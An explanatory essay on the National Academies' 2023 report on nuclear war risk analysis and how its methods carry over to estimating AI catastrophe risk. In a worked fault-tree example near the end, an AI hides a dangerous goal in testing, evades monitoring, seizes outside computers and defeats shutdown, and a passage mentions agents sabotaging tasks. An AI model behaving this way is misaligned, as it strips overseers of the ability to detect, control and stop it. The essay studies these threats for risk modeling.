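# The National Academies' 2023 Report on Nuclear War Risk Analysis as a Model for Estimating AI Risk

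## What the National Academies studied and concluded

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is a study of how analysts can assess two kinds of catastrophe that have almost never happened. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the United States on science and technology, and Congress ordered the study. Its subject is risk analysis: a structured account of what can go wrong, how likely it is, what would follow and over what period. (The committee that wrote it uses "risk assessment" for the same thing.)

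People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have good reason to read the report. Like analysts of nuclear war, they have no series of past disasters to count and rely heavily on expert judgment. Many still publish a single probability for the overall risk. Among other questions, the committee considered how useful such a figure would be for nuclear war.

### From a failure rate to a study of methods

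In 2008 Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published an article on nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Hellman wanted several leading scientific and engineering bodies to "undertake serious studies to estimate its failure rate". Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, credits this proposal with eventually leading to the order from Congress. James Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, began discussing the idea with Hellman in June 2008 and later joined the committee. Their discussions also raised the possibility that neither the scientists nor the national security analysts were ready to make such an estimate, and that someone should first find out whether it was feasible.

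Congress appears to have ordered something closer to the feasibility study than to the estimate. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 (Public Law 116-92) directed the Defense Department to contract with the National Academies for a study of risk analysis methods and their use in assessing nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies appointed a committee of 14 members, with expertise ranging from system modeling and nuclear strategy to the psychology of how people perceive risk. William Ostendorff, a retired Navy officer, and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, co-chaired the committee. The front matter lists Hellman as a reviewer, not a member; the reviewers commented on a draft without endorsing the result.

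The committee had five tasks:

1. Identify the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.
2. Explore the earlier literature on assessing them.
3. Assess what quantitative and nonquantitative methods can contribute, and where they fail.
4. Examine the assumptions about nuclear risk beneath US security strategy.
5. Describe how those methods and assumptions affect the strategy.

Phase I, which produced the 2023 report, used only unclassified material and covered the first three tasks and part of the fourth. Phase II covered the rest with access to classified information.

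None of the five tasks required the committee to perform a risk analysis, and it did not perform one. It gave no probability of nuclear war for any period, so the study cannot be cited as an official estimate of the danger. The co-chairs wrote in their preface that the actual analysis is the job of risk professionals and policy makers in the executive branch. They gave this as their reason for leaving out Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began while the report was in review.

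### Four questions and ten classes of scenario

The National Academies committee defined risk using four questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, what would the consequences be, and over what time might it happen? The first three come from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, and the committee added the fourth from later work by Paté-Cornell.

An estimate of the probability of nuclear war means little without a time period. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance were 1 percent each year, independent of earlier years. The chance of a war would then be about 10 percent over ten years (1 − 0.99^10), roughly the horizon the committee had in mind for its scenarios, and about 40 percent over fifty years.

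Nuclear use could also vary in scale, from one small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several large cities. A quantitative answer can therefore be a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of exceeding that level within the chosen period. "The probability of nuclear war" is one point on the curve, determined by how much damage the speaker counts as a nuclear war.

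To organize its analysis of what can go wrong, the National Academies committee described seven types of paths to nuclear war and three types of nuclear terrorism.

| Danger | Class | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Preventive | A state attacks a nonnuclear or newly nuclear state so that it cannot start a nuclear war later |
| Nuclear war | Preemptive | One side strikes first because it fears the other will, or because it sees a large advantage in doing so |
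| Nuclear war | Escalatory | One side in a conventional war turns to nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear war | Catalytic | A state uses nuclear weapons because nonnuclear weapons threaten its existence or an ally's |
| Nuclear war | Accidental | An unintended mishap leads to war |
| Nuclear war | Unauthorized | A subordinate decides on nuclear use without direction from the leadership |
| Nuclear war | Misinformed | Leaders act on a false warning or a faulty analysis |
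| Nuclear terrorism | Acquired or improvised weapon | Terrorists steal or receive a weapon, or build one from plutonium or highly enriched uranium |
| Nuclear terrorism | Dispersal or exposure device | Terrorists scatter radioactive material or expose people to a contained source |
| Nuclear terrorism | Sabotage | Intruders or insiders attack a nuclear facility |

These are examples, and the committee warned that they overlap and leave things out. A mishap that sets off a false warning belongs to two classes. The omissions matter most when estimating the overall risk, meaning the total probability of the catastrophe by any route in a stated period, because every missing route makes the total too low. The committee thought it "possible and perhaps even likely" that a future nuclear conflict would break out for reasons that today's analysts have completely overlooked. This concern seems to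 apply at least as strongly to lists of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, though the committee did not make this comparison.

### What analysts have to go on

The direct evidence about nuclear war comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which offer only limited information about a conflict fought with modern weapons. The rest of the evidence is indirect. Statistics exist for some parts of the problem, such as how well detectors at a border crossing pick up smuggled material, but they hold only if the system hasn't changed since they were collected.

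Near misses and false alerts can expose weaknesses that persist today. They are hard to use as evidence because people fix some of the faults after each incident but miss others, and because there are few records. The National Academies committee gives the example of the Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland, which lists 13 events involving radiological weapons. One person accounted for ten of them by sending envelopes of radioactive minerals to government offices in Japan over three days, so a yearly rate based on all 13 events would mostly reflect that person's actions.

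Analysts also use data from similar cases, which the committee calls surrogate data. For example, records of missile tests with inert payloads help analysts estimate how reliably the same missile would deliver a nuclear one. They use models for other parts of the problem, such as how radiation spreads and how people behave after an attack. In war games, players work through a crisis, which reveals conditions under which a side might use nuclear weapons. But each game follows only one of many possible courses of events and doesn't directly yield a probability. Red teams, groups that think like the adversary, are good at finding holes in a defense but have much the same limitation. For some parts of the problem, analysts often have only expert judgment to rely on.

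Uncertainty about any of this can come from chance (aleatory uncertainty) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Even someone who knows exactly how often a detector gives a false alarm cannot know whether it will give one today, and that uncertainty is aleatory. Not knowing the false-alarm rate, or what an adversary intends, is epistemic. The National Academies committee separates the two for a practical reason. If lack of knowledge makes a decision hard, and there is time, it may be worth waiting for research or intelligence. If the difficulty is chance, more study won't settle today's outcome, and the main remedy is a more reliable detector or a second, independent one. New information sometimes increases uncertainty by uncovering a source of error that nobody had considered. The committee regards such a discovery as potentially critical to a better decision, so an estimate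 whose range widens after further study hasn't necessarily got worse.

### The conclusions

The National Academies committee reached 11 numbered conclusions and three overall ones. The most basic are that direct evidence about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism is fundamentally lacking, and that any assessment of the overall risk is therefore highly uncertain about both how likely the various scenarios are and what their consequences would be. Scientists understand many of the immediate physical effects of a nuclear explosion well, but they know much less about fires, damage in modern cities and nuclear winter, and even less about what would happen to societies and governments. The committee found it "noteworthy and disturbing" that researchers had paid so little attention to the social and psychological effects since 1986.

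Several of the report's conclusions concern the human judgment that fills gaps in the data. Experts have biases, and decision makers need to know about them. Analysts should state their assumptions about adversaries, the reliability of their data and how to frame the problem, and show how their results depend on those assumptions. There are many interconnected paths to disaster, and many of them depend on what leaders perceive and intend.

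The committee was more hopeful in its remaining conclusions, which are about how risk analysis can be used. It surveyed eleven methods, including game theory and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks a disaster into events and combines their probabilities. It concluded that different methods suit different jobs. It saw a clear use for analyses of component risks, meaning the probability of one step, system failure or class of scenario that contributes to the overall risk. It also thought that comparing the risk under different options may help a decision maker more than an absolute figure.

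The National Academies committee was skeptical about the usefulness of an absolute risk figure. "The policy relevance of an overall risk analysis is unclear," it wrote in its summary, citing the uncertainties and decision makers' different attitudes to risk. In the body of the report, it wrote more harshly that the specific quantitative result "may have little or no policy relevance".

Critics of overall estimates for AI could rely heavily on those two sentences, but both come from the explanatory text around the numbered conclusions. The committee did not claim in either that an estimate is impossible. It wrote that the usefulness of an overall estimate is unclear if decision makers are reluctant or unable to consider the uncertainties. It expressed much more doubt about the final number than about the work of producing it, and went on to write that structuring the problem, exploring the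 scenarios and finding out which gaps in the evidence are fixable "may be of great value".

### The second phase

In Phase II, a partly changed committee held classified meetings over seven months to examine how the US government assesses these risks. The National Academies released an abbreviated public version of the report in 2023, followed by an expanded version, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism: Phase II* (2024). The full text stayed restricted because it contains Controlled Unclassified Information, which is sensitive material that the government protects without classifying it. The committee had access to information only up to the SECRET level, and even at that level it did not receive several key documents, including the classified versions of the National Security Strategy and the Nuclear Posture Review. It judged that the Phase I conclusions needed no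 changes, and it again made no estimate of the risk.

The National Academies committee's main finding was that agencies run many analyses of narrow questions but very few of the overall risk. It named two exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security uses PRA to assess terrorism with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and can do so for the overall risk of an attack. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, produces a qualitative assessment of the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary. Its analysts update the assessment daily, its commander reports on it weekly to the secretary of defense, and the president was briefed on it at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. This was the broadest official assessment of nuclear war the committee found, but Defense Department requirements exclude minor conflicts, emerging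 technologies and accidental launch, which is one of the committee's seven routes to nuclear war.

These two cases offer mixed evidence on the Phase I doubt about policy relevance. Homeland Security has built a quantitative assessment of an overall risk, so an agency can do it, though the committee did not evaluate the quality of the analyses. But the committee could not tell how that work guided strategy across the government, and it reported that other agencies either did not know of the two assessments or dismissed them.

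Most of the officials who shape nuclear strategy relied instead on what the National Academies committee calls "intelligence-informed leadership judgment," in which senior people read the intelligence and decide, often with a worst case or a most likely case in mind. The committee saw a structural gap in this approach. Intelligence agencies study adversaries, but oversight rules keep them from analyzing how those adversaries interact with American plans, even though that interaction is a large part of the risk. Several briefers added that senior leaders seldom take part in exercises involving nuclear use.

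The public version contains one formal recommendation, that Strategic Command share its assessment more widely across federal agencies and the executive branch. The National Academies committee also concluded that the government lacks the ability to analyze how "integrated deterrence", the current strategy of combining military, economic and diplomatic means, might fail and lead to nuclear use. The committee outlined an interagency group under the national security advisor that could do this analysis.

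### What the committee wrote about AI

AI is a minor topic in both phases of the study. In 2023 the committee listed it among the technologies that are changing risk and deterrence. Its most specific remark was that systems using AI may help leaders who must decide quickly in a nuclear crisis, but could also feed biases and flawed information into their decisions, such as "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes produce. The Phase II report lists AI among the technologies that Strategic Command's assessment leaves out.

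In each of these places, the committee treats AI as one more influence on whether a nuclear war begins. It did not examine whether AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, and it offered no advice on estimating that risk. Anyone who applies its conclusions to AI is therefore making an inference and has to defend it. The four questions carry over easily because they come from general risk analysis and don't depend on nuclear weapons. The doubt about overall estimates is harder to apply to AI because the committee based it on the evidence and decision makers involved in nuclear war.

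## Whether a single overall probability can be estimated

The National Academies committee doubted that an overall probability of nuclear war would be very useful for setting policy. Martin Hellman, whose proposal helped bring about the study, thinks even a very rough estimate would be useful. His method uses a few lines of arithmetic and some judgment about history.

### Hellman's method

Former US defense secretaries James Schlesinger and Robert McNamara disagreed about nuclear deterrence. Schlesinger expected the country to need it "more or less in perpetuity", while McNamara thought that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debated whether numbers are needed to judge the risk of nuclear war. Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the internet's basic protocols, thought they were not needed. Hellman thought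 that only numbers would force both sides to justify their positions, and that the numbers did not have to be exact.

Hellman begins by ruling out values that almost nobody would defend. A 1 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war per day is clearly too high, because the chance of getting through a year without one would be 0.99^365, or 2.6 percent. If the risk were one in a million per year, deterrence as now practiced could be expected to last about a million years, which Hellman finds far too optimistic given the record of near misses.

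The next step is to move both limits inward, tenfold at a time, until they reach values someone could reasonably hold. Hellman thinks 10 percent per year is still too high. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for the committee, Hellman calculated that at that rate the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years of deterrence. A rate of 0.1 percent per year seems too low, because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war. Over that period, Hellman would expect about ten crises as grave as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones.

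That leaves 1 percent per year, an order-of-magnitude estimate that Hellman takes to cover a range from roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. He has informally presented the two limits to about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed with both.

The lower limit is weaker than the upper one. It depends on how likely a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is to end in war, and the people who managed that crisis disagreed. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that President Kennedy put the odds between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at no more than 1 in 100. One such crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5 percent per year. Multiplying that rate by Kennedy's odds gives an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.75 percent, well inside Hellman's range, but using Bundy's gives at most 0.015 percent, far below it. Lesser crises would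 add to both results, but anyone who accepts Bundy's estimate has reason to reject 0.1 percent as a lower limit.

Hellman also treats the risk as constant from year to year, although he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses an average because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman justifies using such a rough figure by calculating the risk over about 85 years, the life expectancy of a child born today. If the annual risk is p, the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^85.

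| Annual risk | Chance of war within 85 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 8 percent |
| 0.33 percent | 25 percent |
| 1 percent | 57 percent |
| 3 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

Hellman would accept a risk of one in 100 million per year, about the chance that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction hits the Earth. Every risk in the table is at least 100,000 times higher, so a tenfold error would not change the conclusion that deterrence is too dangerous to rely on indefinitely. A lower limit is sometimes enough to show that a risk is unacceptable, even if its true value remains uncertain. For example, if society decided that it could tolerate at most 0.0001 percent per year, a risk shown to be at least 0.001 percent would be too high.

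Hellman briefed the National Academies committee on this method. The committee concluded that the method "merits further investigation" as a way to estimate the overall risk and that it "has not yet been widely tested". The committee also called the method intuitive and thought it susceptible to the usual problems of asking experts for numbers.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. It is meant to improve on one person's intuition, but specialists share many of the biases that distort everyone's judgment of probability. The National Academies committee described several:

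- **Availability.** Events that are easy to recall or imagine seem more likely. Paths to disaster that nobody can picture get too little weight, or none.
- **Representativeness.** A detailed story seems more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. The committee warned that this could badly distort estimates for detailed scenarios of nuclear war.
- **Probability neglect.** When an outcome is frightening enough, people react to it in much the same way whether it is likely or very unlikely.
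- **Framing.** Clinicians judged a patient more dangerous when they read that 1 in 10 similar people would be violent than when they read "10 percent".

The level of detail in a question also affects people's estimates. In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a death in the United States has an unnatural cause. Their answers were about 70 percent higher when they estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately and added the results, even though they had no new information about how Americans die.

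Experts are also too sure of themselves. In a study by Alpert and Raiffa, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained a quantity's true value. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2 percent of the time, but it did so 41 percent of the time. After a round of feedback, the figure was still 23 percent. More intensive feedback works better, but it burdens everyone involved, and the improvement may not carry over to a new subject.

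Booker points out in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, such as one in a million and one in ten million. Booker advises against asking experts for probabilities unless they are used to thinking in them, and suggests asking for odds, rankings or comparisons instead.

Some methods of combining expert estimates improve the results. Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment, developed one that begins with "seed questions", whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these get more weight in the combined estimate, and some experts get none. In most of the studies where researchers compared them, the weighted estimate was better calibrated than a plain average and better than the best single expert. A United Nations commission accepted the method as an adequate basis for assessing what Iraq owed Kuwait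 for the oil fires of the early 1990s, in a case involving more than $50 billion.

The Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, also selected people by their record. It found that some laypeople forecast world events much better than others. These "superforecasters" often beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

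Both methods depend on outcomes. An analyst can score a forecast about next month's share prices, but there are almost no outcomes against which to score a forecast about nuclear war, and people who answer seed questions on another subject well may not be good at judging nuclear risk. The National Academies committee thought that elicitation practices from other fields could be adapted, but said that the lack of direct experience and the strong emotions involved raise "serious challenges", and that researchers still have to validate the methods for nuclear risks.

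### How far apart the answers are

Forecasters with excellent records can still disagree widely about nuclear risk. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight such forecasters estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes the spread as seven orders of magnitude and notes that nobody seems to have studied systematically whether such disagreement is normal for forecasts of nuclear use. This question was unusually hard because it involved several steps: a war, a decision to use nuclear weapons, and London as a target. Modest disagreements about each step multiply into an enormous disagreement about the overall probability.

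Estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism vary almost as much. Scouras collected estimates of the chance of an attack within a decade that ranged from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent. Formal analysis did not narrow the range. One quantitative study estimated 29 percent per decade, and another estimated less than one in a million per attempt. Scouras also noticed that intuitive estimates tend to be either 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that people judge these risks only coarsely.

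The same pattern appears in a survey that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, reviewed the survey. Of the 85 experts surveyed, 79 estimated the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 20 percent. About 13 chose a value from 50 to 59 percent, while about one person chose a value in each of the ranges just above and just below. Some of those 13 may have meant only that they did not know.

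None of the nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks that the survey covered took place, and Booker and colleagues judged the experts to be poor predictors. The lack of attacks is weaker evidence against the experts than it looks. An event given a 20 percent chance should fail to happen four times out of five. If the four risks were independent, even the average ten-year answers would leave about a 20 percent chance of a decade with no attack of any kind. The experts' disagreement is more damaging, because answers of 5 percent and 90 percent cannot both have been close.

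People may repeat a published estimate without its caveats, as many did with Lugar's survey. Lugar had cautioned that it was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, and 105 of them used or repeated the results without rejecting them, although 15 of those 105 raised some doubts. Only 14 documents mentioned how widely the answers varied.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

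Surveys of AI researchers have similar problems. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group gave a median of 10 percent for the narrower case in which this happened because humans could not control advanced AI.

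The second event is one of the ways the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. A third group considered extinction or disempowerment from AI within the next 100 years. Its median was 5 percent, the same as for the question with no time limit.

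Forecasters with good records give much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments over several months. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 and 12 percent. The arguments did little to close the gap. The superforecasters' good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is some reason to take their estimates seriously, but it doesn't prove that they are right about 2100. The experts may know more about AI, but people who already fear a technology may also be more likely to become experts on its dangers.

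These answers date from 2022 and 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that they are a poor guide to current opinion. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Christiano gave a time frame, but "high" could mean 10 percent to one listener and 60 percent to another. A takeover is also a different event from extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity, so the estimates cannot simply be averaged.

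### The case against giving a number

Some critics think nobody should attach a percentage to such an event. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can calculate the odds or learn them from past cases, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky similarly argued in September 2026 that, without past cases, the danger from AI is a matter of uncertainty rather than risk, and any percentage would be falsely precise.

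There is a lot to support this view. An insurer who misjudges the risk of house fires loses money and corrects the rate, but there is no such feedback to correct an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Because the two estimates look alike, readers may trust them equally, as many did with Lugar's survey. Booker adds that probability describes uncertainty about how an event will turn out, but is poorly suited to uncertainty that comes from conflicting information or the lack of a theory. Analysts of deterrence face plenty of both.

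Cerf objects on more practical grounds that people twist numbers to suit their conclusions, and that those who dislike a result will dispute it anyway. He prefers Hellman's image of a man in an explosive vest who sits down beside you and says he is not a suicide bomber, because the buttons that detonate it are in Washington and Moscow. You would leave at once without calculating the probability of an explosion.

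The image is persuasive because leaving has no downside. Governments seldom have an option like that. Scouras points out that cutting nuclear arsenals might make a war less destructive but also more likely, and that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would help or harm on balance. Slowing AI development would also have harms, including delaying medical advances. When both acting and not acting carry dangers, someone has to judge how large those dangers are.

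This leads to the main reply to the critics, which is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Hellman (2011), in *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, argued that society's resistance to even minor changes in nuclear posture shows that it sees little or no risk in the status quo. A made-up example shows how the implied figure can be worked out. Suppose a government rejects a measure that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the annual risk of a catastrophe, and suppose it values the damage at $100 trillion. If it weighs only expected costs and believes that the measure would work, it is acting as if the annual risk were below 0.002 percent. Officials who say that the risk is unknowable have still made that bet. (They may also have rejected the measure because they doubted that it would work, so the inference is only as good as its assumptions.)

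A stated estimate is also easier to criticize. Because Hellman explains where 0.1 percent comes from, a skeptic can replace Kennedy's odds with Bundy's and see that the lower limit no longer holds. Nobody can test "more or less in perpetuity" this way. The obvious remedy for false precision is to publish a range along with the reasoning, and Booker and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask experts for both.

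A range helps a decision only if it falls entirely on one side of the point where the decision would change. Hellman's does, since he regards even 0.1 percent per year as unacceptable. For AI, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 per year, roughly 5,000 times the asteroid risk that Hellman would accept. By that standard, even this low estimate is far too high. But 0.38 percent is a median, so about half of the superforecasters gave that figure or a lower one, and nothing in the tournament supports treating it as a lower limit.

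## Breaking the risk into parts and comparing options

To choose which safeguard to fund, a government would need to know where each one could interrupt the path to a catastrophe and how much risk that would remove. Accepting the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 would not give it that information.

The National Academies committee saw more promise in narrow questions like these (conclusion 4-5) and in relative risk (conclusion 6-1) than in a figure for the overall risk. Relative risk is how the risk under one option compares with the risk under another.

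### Questions that analysts can answer

The committee gave examples of specific questions. Do the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended? How likely is a particular detector at a border crossing to register a given level of radiation? Which nuclear facilities should inspectors visit, and how often?

Many of these questions are easier to answer because they concern a country's own equipment. An engineer can test a detector by driving a radioactive source past it a thousand times, whereas an event like the Cuban missile crisis can't be repeated. The answers also lead directly to a decision, such as replacing the detector.

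Breaking up a problem also shows where more research would help. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, told the National Academies committee that analysts can divide a path to a nuclear weapon into acquiring the material, processing it, building the device and using it. Analysts usually understand some of these steps better than others, so they can study the least certain or most important step until they are confident enough, then move on to another.

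Some questions about AI risk are also of this type, although the committee did not discuss them. A company can measure how often its monitoring catches an AI agent sabotaging a task, because it can run the agent thousands of times. The result would help the company choose between two monitoring systems, but it would not be an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

### How fault trees and event trees work

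Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) took shape in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Reactor disasters had been too rare to estimate their probability from past cases, so the analysts calculated it from the probabilities of smaller failures. Engineers have since applied PRA to the space shuttle, chemical plants and medical procedures, and have extended it to cover human error and equipment that wears out.

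A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and either one is enough. Cooling fails if both pumps break down or if an operator switches the cooling off by mistake. In the tree, an AND gate joins the two pump failures, and an OR gate joins that pair to the operator's mistake. Suppose also that each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, so both fail one time in 10,000. If the operator makes the mistake one time in 1,000, the total risk is about 11 in 10,000. The operator accounts for ten times as much of that risk as the pumps do, so better training might reduce it far more than a third pump would.

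An event tree starts from a triggering event and works forward. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The first branch is whether the cooling works, and the probability that it doesn't, taken from the fault tree, is 0.0011. The next branch is whether the building holds in the radiation. If it leaks one time in ten after the cooling fails, the chance of a pipe break that ends in a release is 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about one in 9 million per year. Every probability after the first is conditional, meaning it applies only if the earlier events on that path have happened.

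The National Academies committee thought PRA could be difficult to apply to many nuclear threats. Analysts can include only the scenarios they think of. Event trees also grow very quickly, because they show successes as well as failures. A tree with 10 yes-or-no events has 1,024 paths, and one with 20 has more than a million. Analysts have to simplify the tree, and they may remove a path that matters.

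Dependence between events is harder to notice. If both pumps draw on the same power supply, one power cut stops them both, and the figure of one in 10,000 is far too low. The National Academies report describes a real example, although the committee used it to illustrate poor security culture. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. To save money, the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one, and the combined system produced about ten times as many false alarms as before. Guards who have stopped trusting the alarms weaken all three fences at once, so the fences are not independent barriers.

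The committee warned that such dependencies can be difficult or impossible to model accurately without direct evidence, but it still wanted analysts to point them out to decision makers.

### A worked example

Dependence can change an estimate of AI risk enormously. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen:

1. A company deploys an AI system that pursues a dangerous goal.
2. The company's monitoring fails.
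3. An AI system gains control of computers outside the company.
4. Attempts to shut it down fail.

In an example with invented numbers, if each of four steps has a 10 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000.

The steps are probably not independent. A system that can hide a dangerous goal during testing may also be good at evading monitors and breaking into computers. If each later step has a 50 percent chance once the first has happened, the total probability is 0.1 × 0.5^3, or 1.25 percent, which is 125 times the estimate that assumes independence.

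An expert could give the same four estimates in both cases. If the monitoring fails 50 percent of the time when the system has a dangerous goal and about 5.6 percent of the time when it doesn't, it fails 10 percent of the time overall. Four experts could therefore each be right about one step, and an analyst who multiplied their estimates would still be wrong by a factor of 125. The analyst needs to ask the experts how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have happened*.

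Now add a safeguard that halves the probability of the second step and leaves the other conditional probabilities unchanged.

| | Independent steps | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the safeguard | 0.01 percent | 1.25 percent |
| Risk with the safeguard | 0.005 percent | 0.625 percent |
| Relative reduction | Half | Half |
| Absolute reduction | 0.005 percentage points | 0.625 percentage points |

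The safeguard halves the risk in both cases because the other three probabilities are the same with or without it and cancel out in the comparison. An analyst who knows almost nothing about those three steps can still say that this safeguard is better than one that cuts the probability of the second step by a tenth. This is the best reason to think that estimates of relative risk are more reliable than estimates of absolute risk.

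But the analyst can't yet say whether the safeguard is worth buying. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the safeguard prevents an expected $5 billion of damage in the first case and $625 billion in the second. At a price of $50 billion, it would be worth buying only in the second case. The National Academies committee supports using relative risk but cautions that computing it generally requires starting from an absolute value and working out how each option would change that value. My example avoids this only because the safeguard acts on a single step of a single path. To compare it with a safeguard on a different path, the analyst would need to know how large the risk from each path is.

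The other probabilities may also change. The improved monitoring might mainly stop weaker systems, so the ones that get past it would be more capable on average. If that raised the probabilities of the third and fourth steps from 50 to 70 percent, the total would be 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1.2 percent. The safeguard would then have removed almost none of the risk, despite halving the probability of the step it was designed for.

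### From nuclear war to AI

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum have used fault trees to study both nuclear war and AI. In 2013, they and a colleague used a simplified fault tree to structure an analysis of inadvertent nuclear war. In 2016, they used fault trees to map how artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause a catastrophe. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the 2016 work did not quantify the risk, but Barrett and Baum saw it as a foundation for doing so later.

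*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a fuller procedure. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into components with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid, so the method had to change. The assessor starts instead from the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and considers what harm each could lead to, whether through something the system does well or something it does badly. The assessor then traces paths to harm forward from the system, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

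The assessor gives each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a broad likelihood band. To choose the band, the assessor multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. A workbook combines the results into a report card, and the assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind them.

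The bands make sense given the lack of data, and the second and third probabilities are conditional, as they should be. But Wisakanto and colleagues want absolute estimates, which the committee thought less useful. If each of the three probabilities could be off by a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of 1,000.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modeling these links takes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Someone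 still has to supply those probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including the links.

### Two models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good test of the method because they happen all the time, so analysts have some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the expected annual damage in dollars:

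*attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

They split the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, and experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. This deals with the main error in the worked example.

The team first estimated the damage without useful AI, from incident data and expert review. It then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve progressively harder tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses, giving about 50 each. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different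 experts. A computer then drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range for the total.

The AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase across them. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder the attackers, but the experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average. The fall may therefore be due more to the method than to AI.

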